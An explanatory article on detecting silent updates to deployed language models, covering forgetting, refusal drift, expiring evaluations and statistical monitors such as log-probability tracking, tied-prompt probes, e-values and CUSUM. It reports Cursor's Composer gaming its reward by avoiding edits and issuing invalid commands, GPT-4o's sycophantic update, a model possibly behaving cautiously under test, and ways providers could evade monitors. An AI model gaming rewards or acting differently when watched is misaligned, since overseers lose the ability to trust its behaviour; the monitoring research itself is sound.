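Shenfeld and colleagues' main experiment used a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so a network could be completely right in many ways. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, answers 4 90% of the time and 8 the other 10%. After further training, one version answers 4 in 95% of cases and 8 in 5%, while another answers 4 in 10% and 8 in 90%. Both score 100%, but the first has a KL divergence from the original of only 0.03 bits, and the second about 2.5. The researchers measured how much networks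 trained in different ways had forgotten about a second task, recognising pictures of clothing. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used.

Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some networks' weights changed a great deal but the networks forgot little, while others did the reverse. A fingerprint based on weights may therefore be a poor guide to whether an update has damaged older skills. Changes in the model's answers are more informative.

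The relationship was weaker in language models. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation, and Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether the pattern holds in the largest models. Chen, Razin and colleagues agree about the value of on-policy data, but found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. A customer would also struggle to calculate the KL divergence, because this requires prompts from the task that the provider trained on, which the provider may not disclose, and is difficult without token probabilities.

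Forgotten abilities may also be relatively easy to recover. Chen, Razin and colleagues cite studies in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt brought them back. A fall in a test score can therefore mean that a model has stopped showing an ability it still has, as the critics of the GPT-4 study argued.

Researchers have several ways to limit forgetting during training. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes mixing old examples in with new ones, limiting changes in the weights that matter most for earlier skills, and adding capacity for new skills. It also covers Google's Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others hardly at all. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said in the article that Google's results do not solve the problem, and that a model which keeps learning could behave differently for different users. Cursor is exploring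 versions of Composer for particular organisations. If Cursor served these versions under one name, a fingerprint taken from one organisation's version might not match the model that another receives.

### How small updates add up

Changes too small to notice in one update can add up to a large change over many. A model that gets a new checkpoint every five hours is updated 144 times in 30 days. If each update lowered the rate at which it refuses a certain kind of request by 0.1 percentage points, the rate would fall by about 14 points in a month. If each update were instead equally likely to raise or lower the rate by that amount, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the typical net change would be about 1.2 points.

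With 1,000 answers per measurement and a refusal rate near 50%, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points from sampling alone, so a tester could not detect any single update. The total change over the month would be obvious if every update moved the rate in the same direction, but undetectable if the directions were random.

User feedback can make a model drift in a consistent direction. In a hypothetical example from the Oxford article, CodeBot refuses a request and the user objects that they are a security professional who needs the code for a legitimate test. Most people who object are telling the truth. If training rewards whatever satisfies users, CodeBot will gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it or intended the change.

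The problem is worse than it would seem from honest users alone, because a malicious user who gets the code will also be satisfied. A reward based only on satisfaction doesn't measure the harm an answer does later. Training on it would favour compliance even if many of the users who objected were lying.

On-policy training reduces forgetting, in which a model loses a behaviour as a side effect of learning something else. It would not prevent the drop in refusals in the CodeBot example, because the training there rewards refusing less.

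There is no public record of a deployed model losing its refusals in this way, but Cursor has documented similar effects on other behaviour. Composer's training penalised bad edits but not clarifying questions, so the model began to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits. It would have made far fewer edits if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. At another point, Cursor was discarding examples in which Composer called a tool with an invalid command. The model started to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing.

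Jackson and colleagues argue that such problems are easier to find in a live product than in a simulation, since real users complain when a model doesn't do its job. This is plausible for programming, where both the user and the company want working code. It is less reassuring about refusals, because people who get what they asked for have no reason to complain when a model fails to refuse. GPT-4o's sycophantic update did well in its trial with users for much the same reason.

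### Evaluations that expire

When a government institute tests a model before release, its report is useful because customers receive the same model. The Oxford article argues that this would no longer be true with continual learning, because users would meet a long series of later versions, and each update would make the report a little less accurate. For example, CodeBot might refuse to write malicious software at first, then learn about ways to break into computers from legitimate conversations with security researchers.

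How quickly a report goes out of date depends on its findings. A model that fell just short of a dangerous ability could reach it after a small update, whereas one that showed no sign of it would probably need more training. Even a wide margin gives only limited assurance, because capabilities can change suddenly.

Outside evaluators would find it hard to test often enough to keep up with releases. If an evaluation took two weeks, a provider working at Composer's fastest pace could release 67 checkpoints in that time. Cursor's own tests are quick enough to run before every release, but they mainly check for a decline in programming performance. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests because none of them measured sycophancy.

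Repeated testing could also affect the model. The Oxford article warns that a model trained on evaluators' conversations might learn to behave more cautiously whenever a prompt resembled a test. But a full set of Bruckner's probes produces only 1,200 one-word answers, which would be a negligible part of the billions of tokens in one of Composer's cycles. A large, frequent programme of safety testing might have more influence, particularly if the provider gave its results extra weight in training.

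Even without continual learning, it can become impossible to establish whether the system now behind a name is the one that a safety claim described. Ristea and Mavroudis call such a claim "unbound". It may still be true, but a regulator cannot rely on it. Their example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. After reports in December 2025 that Grok could produce sexualised images of minors, authorities in Europe and the United States demanded action. It remained unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI had deployed to fix the problem.

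The Oxford article proposes several remedies, including limits on how far a model may drift and checks on its internal features. If researchers could identify the features that make a model refuse, they could check after every update whether those features were still intact, which might reveal a change before it showed in the model's answers. According to the article, the tools for this do not yet exist, because current methods describe a fixed network and cannot reliably follow a feature through further training. The checks would also require access to the model's weights.

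## Detecting a change from a model's outputs

A customer who can't inspect a model's weights has to infer a change from what the endpoint returns. The usual statistical tool is a two-sample test, which compares a sample of answers from a reference with a sample from the endpoint to assess whether a single unchanged model could plausibly have produced both. A tester can check whether a provider serves the open model it advertises by running the published weights and using that copy as the reference. With access only to the endpoint, the tester can use its answers from last month as the reference and check whether it has changed since.

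### The p-value

The test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the model has not changed. The tester measures a distance between the two samples and calculates the p-value, the probability that an unchanged model would produce a distance at least as large. If the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, often 5%, the tester reports a change.

A permutation test, like the one in *PTED*, pools the old and new answers and regroups them to get the p-value. This works because the labels "old" and "new" make no difference if the model is unchanged. Suppose three old answers are all 42 and three new ones are all 47. There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three, and only two separate the 42s from the 47s, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. Three answers on each side cannot justify an alarm at the 5% level, however complete the change. With four on each side, the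 smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 3%. Larger samples have too many divisions to list, so a program tries a thousand or so at random.

The significance level sets how often the test raises a false alarm when the model hasn't changed. The test's power, the probability of detecting a real change, depends on the size of the change, the number of answers and the choice of distance. A test with little power will usually detect no change whether or not there was one, so that result is weak evidence that the model is the same. Repeating the test also produces more false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise more than one a day on average, even if the model never changed.

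### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied a two-sample test to whole passages of text. Their distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, y and y′ are two answers from the endpoint, and k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If the reference always answers "red car" and the endpoint always answers "red bus", two answers from the same source agree in both positions, but answers from different sources agree only in the first. The distance is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

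Because k compares each position separately, it can't detect a change in how words combine. Suppose the reference answers "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while the endpoint answers "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Each word is as common in its position for the endpoint as for the reference, so all three averages are 1 and the distance is 0, although the two never give the same answer. A measure that counted only identical answers would detect this difference and, with enough data, any other. But long answers hardly ever repeat word for word, so a few hundred of them would contain almost no matches. In most of Gao and colleagues' experiments, the position-by-position count detected changes with far fewer answers.

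They tried it on five open models, which continued each of 25 Wikipedia passages about ten times, for up to 50 tokens. They then quantised the models to 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight, or added a watermark. At the 5% level the median power was 77.4%, but power varied widely. The test always detected the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B, but flagged the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, slightly above the 5% expected for an unchanged model. Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The test detected it more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test passages were not.

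In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed significantly from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, because either is an accepted way to run the model. Eleven of the 31 failed. The most expensive audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the answers from its Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers, and one of them, Together AI, passed every test. The researchers disclosed that Liang, one of the team, co-founded Together AI, and said that no provider saw the results before publication.

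A failed audit shows that a provider's outputs differ from the reference, but not necessarily that the provider substituted another model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference answers, but a provider with the correct weights could produce that pattern by ignoring the requested temperature. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own decoding settings, default system prompts and software, usually without documenting them. A comparison with a single reference deployment therefore can't distinguish these legitimate choices from substitution. Gao and colleagues allowed for two precisions, but a full list of acceptable configurations would be much longer.

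A missing space can be enough to make a test flag a model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer. They compared the texts character by character, so one missing character shifted all the later ones. When they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

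Their own test takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the model. It ranks the endpoint's answer among the 100 by how unlikely its tokens are under the local model. If the two models are the same, the ranks over many prompts are spread evenly from lowest to highest, and any bunching indicates a difference. The prompts are ordinary questions from real users, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test. But the test needs a local copy, so it can't check a closed model such as GPT or Claude. Neither this test nor the MMD test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

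### Comparing token probabilities

A sampled token doesn't show how likely the model was to produce it. Suppose an update lowers the probability of one token from 61% to 54%. A tester who sees only the tokens needs about 400 answers before the update and 400 after for the difference to reach two standard errors. Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. With these, the tester can read both probabilities almost directly, with only small errors from fluctuations in the serving stack.

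The log-probability tracking of Chauvin and colleagues takes advantage of this. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and stores the log-probabilities that come with it, usually for between 5 and 20 tokens. After several repetitions before and after, the tester averages the log-probability of each token and computes

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the two samples and n is the number of different tokens seen in either. A token missing from one response gets the lowest value in that response, since its true value can't be higher. If two tokens move from averages of −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.62 and −1.04, S is (0.12 + 0.16)/2, or 0.14. A permutation test then shows whether serving noise alone could have produced it.

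The letter "x" is unrelated to whatever the provider may have changed, but it works as a probe because ordinary fine-tuning shifts weights throughout a model, which alters the probabilities after almost any prompt. Longer prompts increased AUC by only about one percentage point.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some versions on 1 to 512 conversations, one per training step. In others they deleted a fraction of the weights or added random noise to them. The conversations came from users of GPT-4 and resembled what the models would already say, which made the fine-tuning hard to detect.

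With ten samples on each side, log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.915, a test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions reached 0.878, and Model Equality Testing reached 0.670. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap widely, so their average AUCs alone do not establish which is better. The difference was clearer on the smallest changes. Tracking still worked well when the researchers had deleted one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions worked well only when one in 16 was deleted, and Model Equality Testing only when half were.

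All the methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a model's weights through a small set of added numbers instead of training the weights directly. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The claim that tracking can detect a single training step therefore applies only to ordinary fine-tuning.

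### Live monitoring with log-probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, mostly in the second half of 2025. They had no record of when providers made changes, so they set a strict rule. Their program compared each set of 24 consecutive responses with the next 24. It reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

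The program reported 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected models with published weights, whose users might have expected more stability. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one suspected change was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the pieces of text attached to them changed.

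None of the 37 was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, even though Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's configuration labels changed constantly. The two studies cover different periods, since the labels date from March to May 2026, but their findings would be compatible even for the same months. An S above 1 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7 or more, and a routine hardware or software change may well have a much smaller effect. The shift from 61% to 54% in the earlier example would not have triggered an alarm.

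The absence of alarms at OpenAI also does not rule out changes there. The program observed the 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years, so it could have raised no alarms even if the true rate were 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year. It did detect a change in OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a later method from the same research group, gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It sends border inputs at the lowest available temperature. These are prompts after which two tokens have almost exactly the same score.

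The formula for token probabilities explains why. If only two tokens matter and their scores differ by g, the leading token has a probability of

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T))

A low temperature T magnifies the gap g. The table shows the effect of a small weight update that raises g by 0.01, first for a prompt where the top tokens were tied and then for one where the leading token was already ahead by 1.

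| Temperature | Tied prompt: before and after | Gap of 1: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% and 50.2% | 73.1% and 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% and 52.5% | 99.995% and 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% and 73.1% | 100% and 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% and 99.995% | 100% and 100% |

At temperature 1, no realistic number of answers would reveal the update. At temperature 0.001, a tied prompt, which gave two answers equally often before the update, almost always gives the same one afterwards. The other prompt shows no change.

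The same comparison can be put as a signal-to-noise ratio. If the gap changes by a small amount δ, the signal is the resulting change in p, and the noise is the standard deviation of one sampled answer. The square of their ratio is approximately

p(1 − p)δ²/T²

At a tie, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ as T approaches zero, so the ratio grows without limit. When one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any vocabulary size and almost every direction in which the weights could move.

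In theory, exact ties should almost never happen, but the researchers found them on most endpoints. They attribute this to rounding, which can make two close scores equal, and to serving noise, which can put either score ahead on a given request. B3IT thus uses the variation at temperature 0 that other tests have to allow for.

To find border inputs, the tester sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases, and the tester will then discard it, but extra repetitions would usually use more requests than they saved. The tester keeps five border inputs and records 50 reference answers to each.

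The simplest way to decide at a later check whether the model has changed is a support-mismatch test, which reports a change if any token appears in one sample but not in the other. The support of a distribution is the set of answers that can occur. Suppose that two tokens tied at enrolment and the updated model always gives one of them. The test would miss this change only if all 50 reference answers were that token, which is practically impossible.

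False alarms are harder to avoid. If two tokens are still tied, n new answers will all be the same token with probability 2 × (½)ⁿ. With three new answers per prompt, each prompt has a 25% chance of a false alarm, so at least one of five prompts would raise one in 76% of checks. Eight new answers per prompt would reduce the chance for each prompt to 0.8%.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues still used three answers per prompt, but they measured how far the proportions of answers had moved, averaged over the five prompts. Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, but if all the ties still held, all five prompts would give unanimous answers only about once in 1,024 checks.

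On a version of TinyChange extended to nine models, this version of the test reached an AUC of about 0.90 overall and 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning. That is impressive for 15 one-token answers, but a single check would still be too unreliable to justify accusing a provider of changing its model.

### Live monitoring with tied prompts

In early 2026 the researchers searched 93 endpoints and found border inputs on 53. They checked those 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the distance stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

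One of the eight has a documented cause. Together AI's public changelog shows that on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Two more involved a DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same DeepSeek model to a newer version on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have done the same. The Mistral change is the only one of the 45 suspected changes in the two live studies that a provider's own records confirm.

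Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The studies covered different endpoints and months and used different alarm rules, so the higher rate is not evidence that changes became more frequent. The four-day rule excludes brief changes, such as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

Border inputs are specific to a model. A prompt that tied on one endpoint was hardly more likely than other prompts to tie on an endpoint serving a different model (odds ratio 1.07). Even when another provider served the same model, the odds ratio was only 2.40. A tester therefore can't rely on ties found at the developer's own endpoint to check a reseller.

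Once an update has broken a tie, the prompt behaves like the one with a gap of 1 in the table. Another small update will leave its answer unchanged, so a tester who keeps using the old prompts may miss the next change. Searching for new ties after each change avoids this, and the initial search and reference answers cost less than half a cent per endpoint. The letter "x" can be reused after an update because its log-probabilities remain informative.

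### Access, cost and blind spots

The costs in this table are for a full check every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin and colleagues published figures of $146 and $0.14 for the first two methods, but these cover only one request per prompt each hour, and a full check needs ten. The AUC for B3IT comes from the larger set of models.

| | Model Equality Testing | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
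|---|---|---|---|
| What the endpoint must return | Text | Log-probabilities | Text, including the first token the model writes |
| Requests per check | 250 | 10 | 15 |
| Longest answer | 50 tokens | 1 token | 1 token |
| Yearly cost of a full check every hour | About $1,460 | About $1.40 | $2.20 |
| AUC on TinyChange | 0.670 | 0.915 | About 0.90 |
| Main blind spots | Slight quantisation, new combinations of the same words | LoRA, changes that affect only later tokens | Changes that affect only later tokens, further changes after a tie breaks |

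Cost determines whether anyone runs such tests regularly. The DailyBench project tested five models on a set of ordinary benchmarks four times a day, and its creator stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Model Equality Testing is expensive to run hourly but reasonable for an occasional audit, and it tests the longer answers that customers read.

The cheap methods check only the first token, so they can miss changes that affect only later tokens. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, and the first token might not change. Chauvin and colleagues consider such cases rare, but a larger reasoning budget could also leave the first token unchanged.

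Some endpoints also lack the access these methods need, or lose it later. B3IT found no border inputs on about a quarter of the 131 endpoints in a later survey. On two of them, the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it wrote. The cheapest way to track log-probabilities stopped working for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter on 24 September 2025, when OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output.

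A provider that wants to avoid detection poses a more serious problem. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well text alone can expose a quantised substitute by training classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. Every classifier was right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Benchmark scores hardly helped either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

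Comparing answers word for word at temperature 0 did not work, because no provider's answers to 100 questions all matched those of a local copy. Model Equality Testing could detect some substitutions when every request went to an 8-bit version of the model. When Cai and colleagues sent only a fifth of the requests to the 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider.

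B3IT detects much smaller changes than the methods in that study, but partial substitution would weaken it too. Suppose a fifth of requests go to a version that always gives one of two tied tokens. That token's share rises from 50% to 60%, and the chance that three answers agree rises only from 25% to 28%. The same applies when an honest provider sends a small share of its traffic to a new snapshot before a full release.

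A dishonest provider could also easily recognise a stream of requests consisting of the letter "x" and send them to the original model. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this trick risks creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would harm a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This argument is reasonable for large companies, but an anonymous reseller has less reputation to lose.

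Cai and colleagues concluded that no method based on software alone could reliably detect a change by a provider determined to hide it. They favoured hardware attestation through trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, using these environments reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3%. But the provider has to agree to use them, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

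### Why a large distance need not mean a dangerous model

None of these tests measures what a model can do or how much harm it could cause, so a harmless update can trigger the same alarm as a dangerous one. The p-value doesn't show how serious a change is either, because with enough answers even a trivial change will produce a very small p-value.

Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two versions accounted for only 39% of the variation in their difference in accuracy on programming problems. Some pairs were far apart even though both versions solved fewer than a tenth of the problems. In one such pair, Perplexity's version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote incorrect code and a 4-bit version wrote nonsense.

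Some dangerous changes are easy to detect. Zhu and colleagues added hidden system prompts that told models to ignore their safety rules, and their test detected these prompts much more reliably than it detected quantisation. But the test also detected fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and a positive result would not have shown which of the two changes had occurred.

A monitor can detect changes only at the endpoint it queries, so a lack of alarms doesn't prove safety. Three times in 2025, Grok users on the social network X received answers from a version with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If the changes affected only Grok on X, a test of xAI's developer endpoint would have missed them.

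## Monitoring repeatedly without constant false alarms

Anyone who monitors an endpoint has to repeat these tests, and the false alarms add up. A year has 8,760 hours, so an hourly test at the 5% level raises about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changes. The people receiving them would probably stop checking, and could then miss the alarm for a real change.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect in a common arrangement, where a company uses one language model as a judge to score another model's answers. The judge's provider can update it without notice, so Li kept 200 answers that people had already scored and had the judge re-score one of them at every fifth step. In runs where nothing changed, a z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, still raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one data set and 67% on another.

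The simplest remedy is a stricter significance level for each check. Dividing 5% by the 8,760 hourly checks in a year keeps the chance of any false alarm that year below 5%, but raising an alarm then takes a standardised difference of about 4.5 instead of 2. A permutation test would need about 175,000 shuffles instead of the usual thousand. In their live study of log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues instead used a strict rule of thumb, which has no known false-alarm rate. Real changes usually last, so a tester can also combine the evidence from successive checks, which neither approach does.

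### Betting against an unchanged model

One way to combine the evidence is with e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the model has not changed, so a large e-value is evidence of a change.

The usual explanation is a betting game. A gambler who suspects that a model has changed starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new answer, at odds that would be fair if the model were the same. For a yes-or-no probe, the money after answer t is

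Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(xₜ − p₀))

where xₜ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", p₀ is the share of "yes" at enrolment, and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose that p₀ is 0.6 and the gambler thinks "yes" has become more common. With λ = 1, each "yes" multiplies the money by 1.4 and each "no" multiplies it by 0.4. If the model is unchanged, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain.

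Now suppose the model starts saying "yes" 90% of the time. Five "yes" answers in a row raise the money from 1 to 5.4, a "no" cuts it to 2.2, and seven more "yes" answers raise it to 22.7. The tester reports a change once the money reaches 20, which here happens at the thirteenth answer.

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however often the tester looks. Imagine many gamblers who each start with 1 unit, bet on an unchanged model and stop if they reach 20. The game is fair at every step, so on average they finish with no more than 1 unit. If more than 5% of them reached 20, the average would exceed 1 even if all the others lost everything. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) states the general rule, known as Ville's inequality, that a threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α, however long the monitoring lasts.

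However, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that tests valid at any time have less power than tests with a fixed sample size. In the example, a tester who had planned to collect exactly ten answers would have seen nine "yes" answers, a result with a p-value of 4.6%, and could have reported the change three answers earlier. But checking the results before the tenth answer, or continuing after it, would have raised that tester's false-alarm rate.

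The gambler must choose λ before seeing the next answer but can base the choice on all the earlier ones. Li's program sets λ from the average and spread of past differences. On one of the data sets, it also runs ten games at once, one for higher scores and one for lower scores on each of five criteria. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, it raises an alarm only when one of the games reaches 100, instead of 10.

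Li's method raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged runs. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average scores moved by no more than 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the switch in 97% of runs on one data set and 83% on the other, but detection was slow, typically taking about 100 re-scored answers.

### Accumulating small deviations

An older method for combining evidence is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of the standardised differences z from successive checks, after subtracting a small allowance k from each:

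Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

While nothing has changed, the allowance tends to lower the total, which never goes below zero. Suppose the allowance k is 0.5, the threshold is 5, and six checks give differences of 1.5, 1.2, 1.8, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.4. None would be significant alone, but the total rises through 1.0, 1.7, 3.0, 3.4 and 4.5 to 5.4, which triggers an alarm.

If the noise is normally distributed and independent between checks, these settings give a false alarm about once in 930 checks, or about nine times a year with hourly checks. Adding a second total to detect falls would double the false alarm rate. When the true difference shifts by one standard deviation, CUSUM takes about 10 checks to detect it. Testing each check separately, with the same false alarm rate, would raise an alarm only for a difference above 3.07 standard deviations and would take about 52 checks to detect the same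 shift.

Without the restart at zero, a gambler who keeps betting against an unchanged model would slowly lose money and have to win it back once the model changed. In the earlier example, 100 typical answers from the unchanged model would leave the gambler with less than a ten-millionth of a unit. Detecting a change to 90% "yes" would then take about 92 answers instead of about 14. Smaller bets would reduce the loss but also slow the gains.

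Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, combine the two methods by letting the gambler start again with 1 unit whenever the money falls below that amount. Their formula is

Mₜ = eₜ × max(Mₜ₋₁, 1)

where eₜ is the latest multiplier. With unlimited restarts, someone betting against an unchanged model will probably get lucky eventually, so the guarantee has to change. A threshold of 1/α now ensures that the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm, is at least 1/α. A tester who collects one answer an hour and accepts one false alarm a year on average would set the threshold at 8,760. The change to 90% "yes" would then take about 43 answers to detect.

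If the distributions before and after the change are both known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same average run length, as Shin and colleagues recount. But people monitoring a model rarely know how its next version will behave. Li also tried Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, after setting its threshold on 60 unchanged runs. It kept false alarms to 8% and 3% on the two data sets, but detected the switch between Gemini models in only 8% and 40% of runs. A method with a fixed allowance can miss a shift smaller than the allowance, though Li does not establish that this caused the missed detections.

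Adding up evidence across checks also adds up any error in the reference. If the reference and each check contain 100 answers, a reference that is off by one standard error shifts every later difference by about 0.7 in the same direction. That exceeds the allowance of 0.5, so the total would reach 5 in about 24 checks even if the model had not changed. With 10,000 answers in the reference, the shift would be only about 0.1. A reference for continuous monitoring therefore needs to be much larger than the individual checks.

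In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) study the same problem for betting methods that reuse one stored reference. They prove that the average run length approaches its guaranteed level as the reference grows, provided the program choosing the bets never sees the reference answers. A program that saw them could win bets by exploiting accidental features of the reference. In their experiments, 30 reference examples were enough.

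Their program also learns what to bet on. They tested it on notes from software that drafts medical records at the University of California, San Francisco, using the 60 days before and after a known model update. Programs that learned from the incoming notes detected the update much faster than programs that monitored for a fixed kind of change. This approach needs no probes, but it monitors ordinary use, so a change in how doctors edit the drafts can also raise an alarm.

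### A monitor for commercial endpoints

Stability Monitor, which Leshin and colleagues described in March 2026, applies e-values to behavioural fingerprints. Each fingerprint takes 800 requests with answers of a few tokens. For each prompt, the service measures the energy distance between the new and baseline answers. It adds up these distances and uses a permutation test to turn the total into a p-value. It repeats this every few hours, converts the p-values into e-values and reports a change when the combined evidence passes a threshold. The latest fingerprint then becomes the new baseline.

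One standard conversion is e = 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.04 into an e-value of 2.5 and a p-value of 1 into 0.5. A single p-value would have to be below about 0.0006 to give an e-value of 20, but four p-values of 0.04 in a row would give e-values that multiply to 39. Weak evidence can therefore trigger an alarm if it persists, though one odd result usually can't.

Leshin and colleagues tested the service on models that they ran themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour and making one change at a time:

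| Type of change | Example | Fingerprints needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantisation | Qwen2.5-14B from 16 to 8 bits | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The temperature result shows the benefit of accumulating evidence across fingerprints. With the conversion above and a threshold of 20, an alarm after 18 fingerprints would correspond to a typical p-value of about 0.18, which is too weak to indicate a change on its own. This is only an illustration, because Leshin and colleagues do not publish their own formula or threshold.

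They also report no long-run rate of false alarms. Multiplying e-values is safe only if, when the model hasn't changed, each e-value would still average at most 1 given the earlier results. Because the service compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline, an unrepresentative baseline could produce a series of low p-values. In November 2025 the service recorded no changes in Kimi K2 at the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, which suggests that false alarms are not constant. At DeepInfra, another provider of the same model, nearly every fingerprint triggered an alarm.

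The DeepInfra alarms were not necessarily false in the statistical sense, because the answers may really have kept changing as requests went to different machines. In December 2025 the service reported a change at the provider Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. That alarm was correct, but it would not have been useful to a customer who cared only about the weights.

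The same 800 requests work for every endpoint and remain usable after an alarm, whereas B3IT requires a search for new tied prompts. Hourly checks would require 19,200 requests a day, compared with 360 for B3IT, which uses 15 per check.

### Allowing a set amount of change

E-values limit how often a tester reports a change that did not happen, but they don't reduce reports of real changes that are unimportant. Those reports become more likely as evidence accumulates. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift in a deployed system can come from the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves or its refusal policy. A customer has to decide which of these matter and how much change to accept.

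Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, build the second decision into the null hypothesis. Their test assumes that the distance between the old and new behaviour is at most ε, a tolerance chosen by the tester, and raises an alarm only on evidence that it is larger. An automatic scorer first rates each answer from 0 to 1 for one kind of behaviour, such as toxicity. For each prompt, the gambler's money changes by the factor

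S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b is the score of the old model's answer and b′ the score of the new one's. The function φ is a small neural network, trained on the earlier scores to tell the two models apart. The distance is the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any network of the permitted kind could find.

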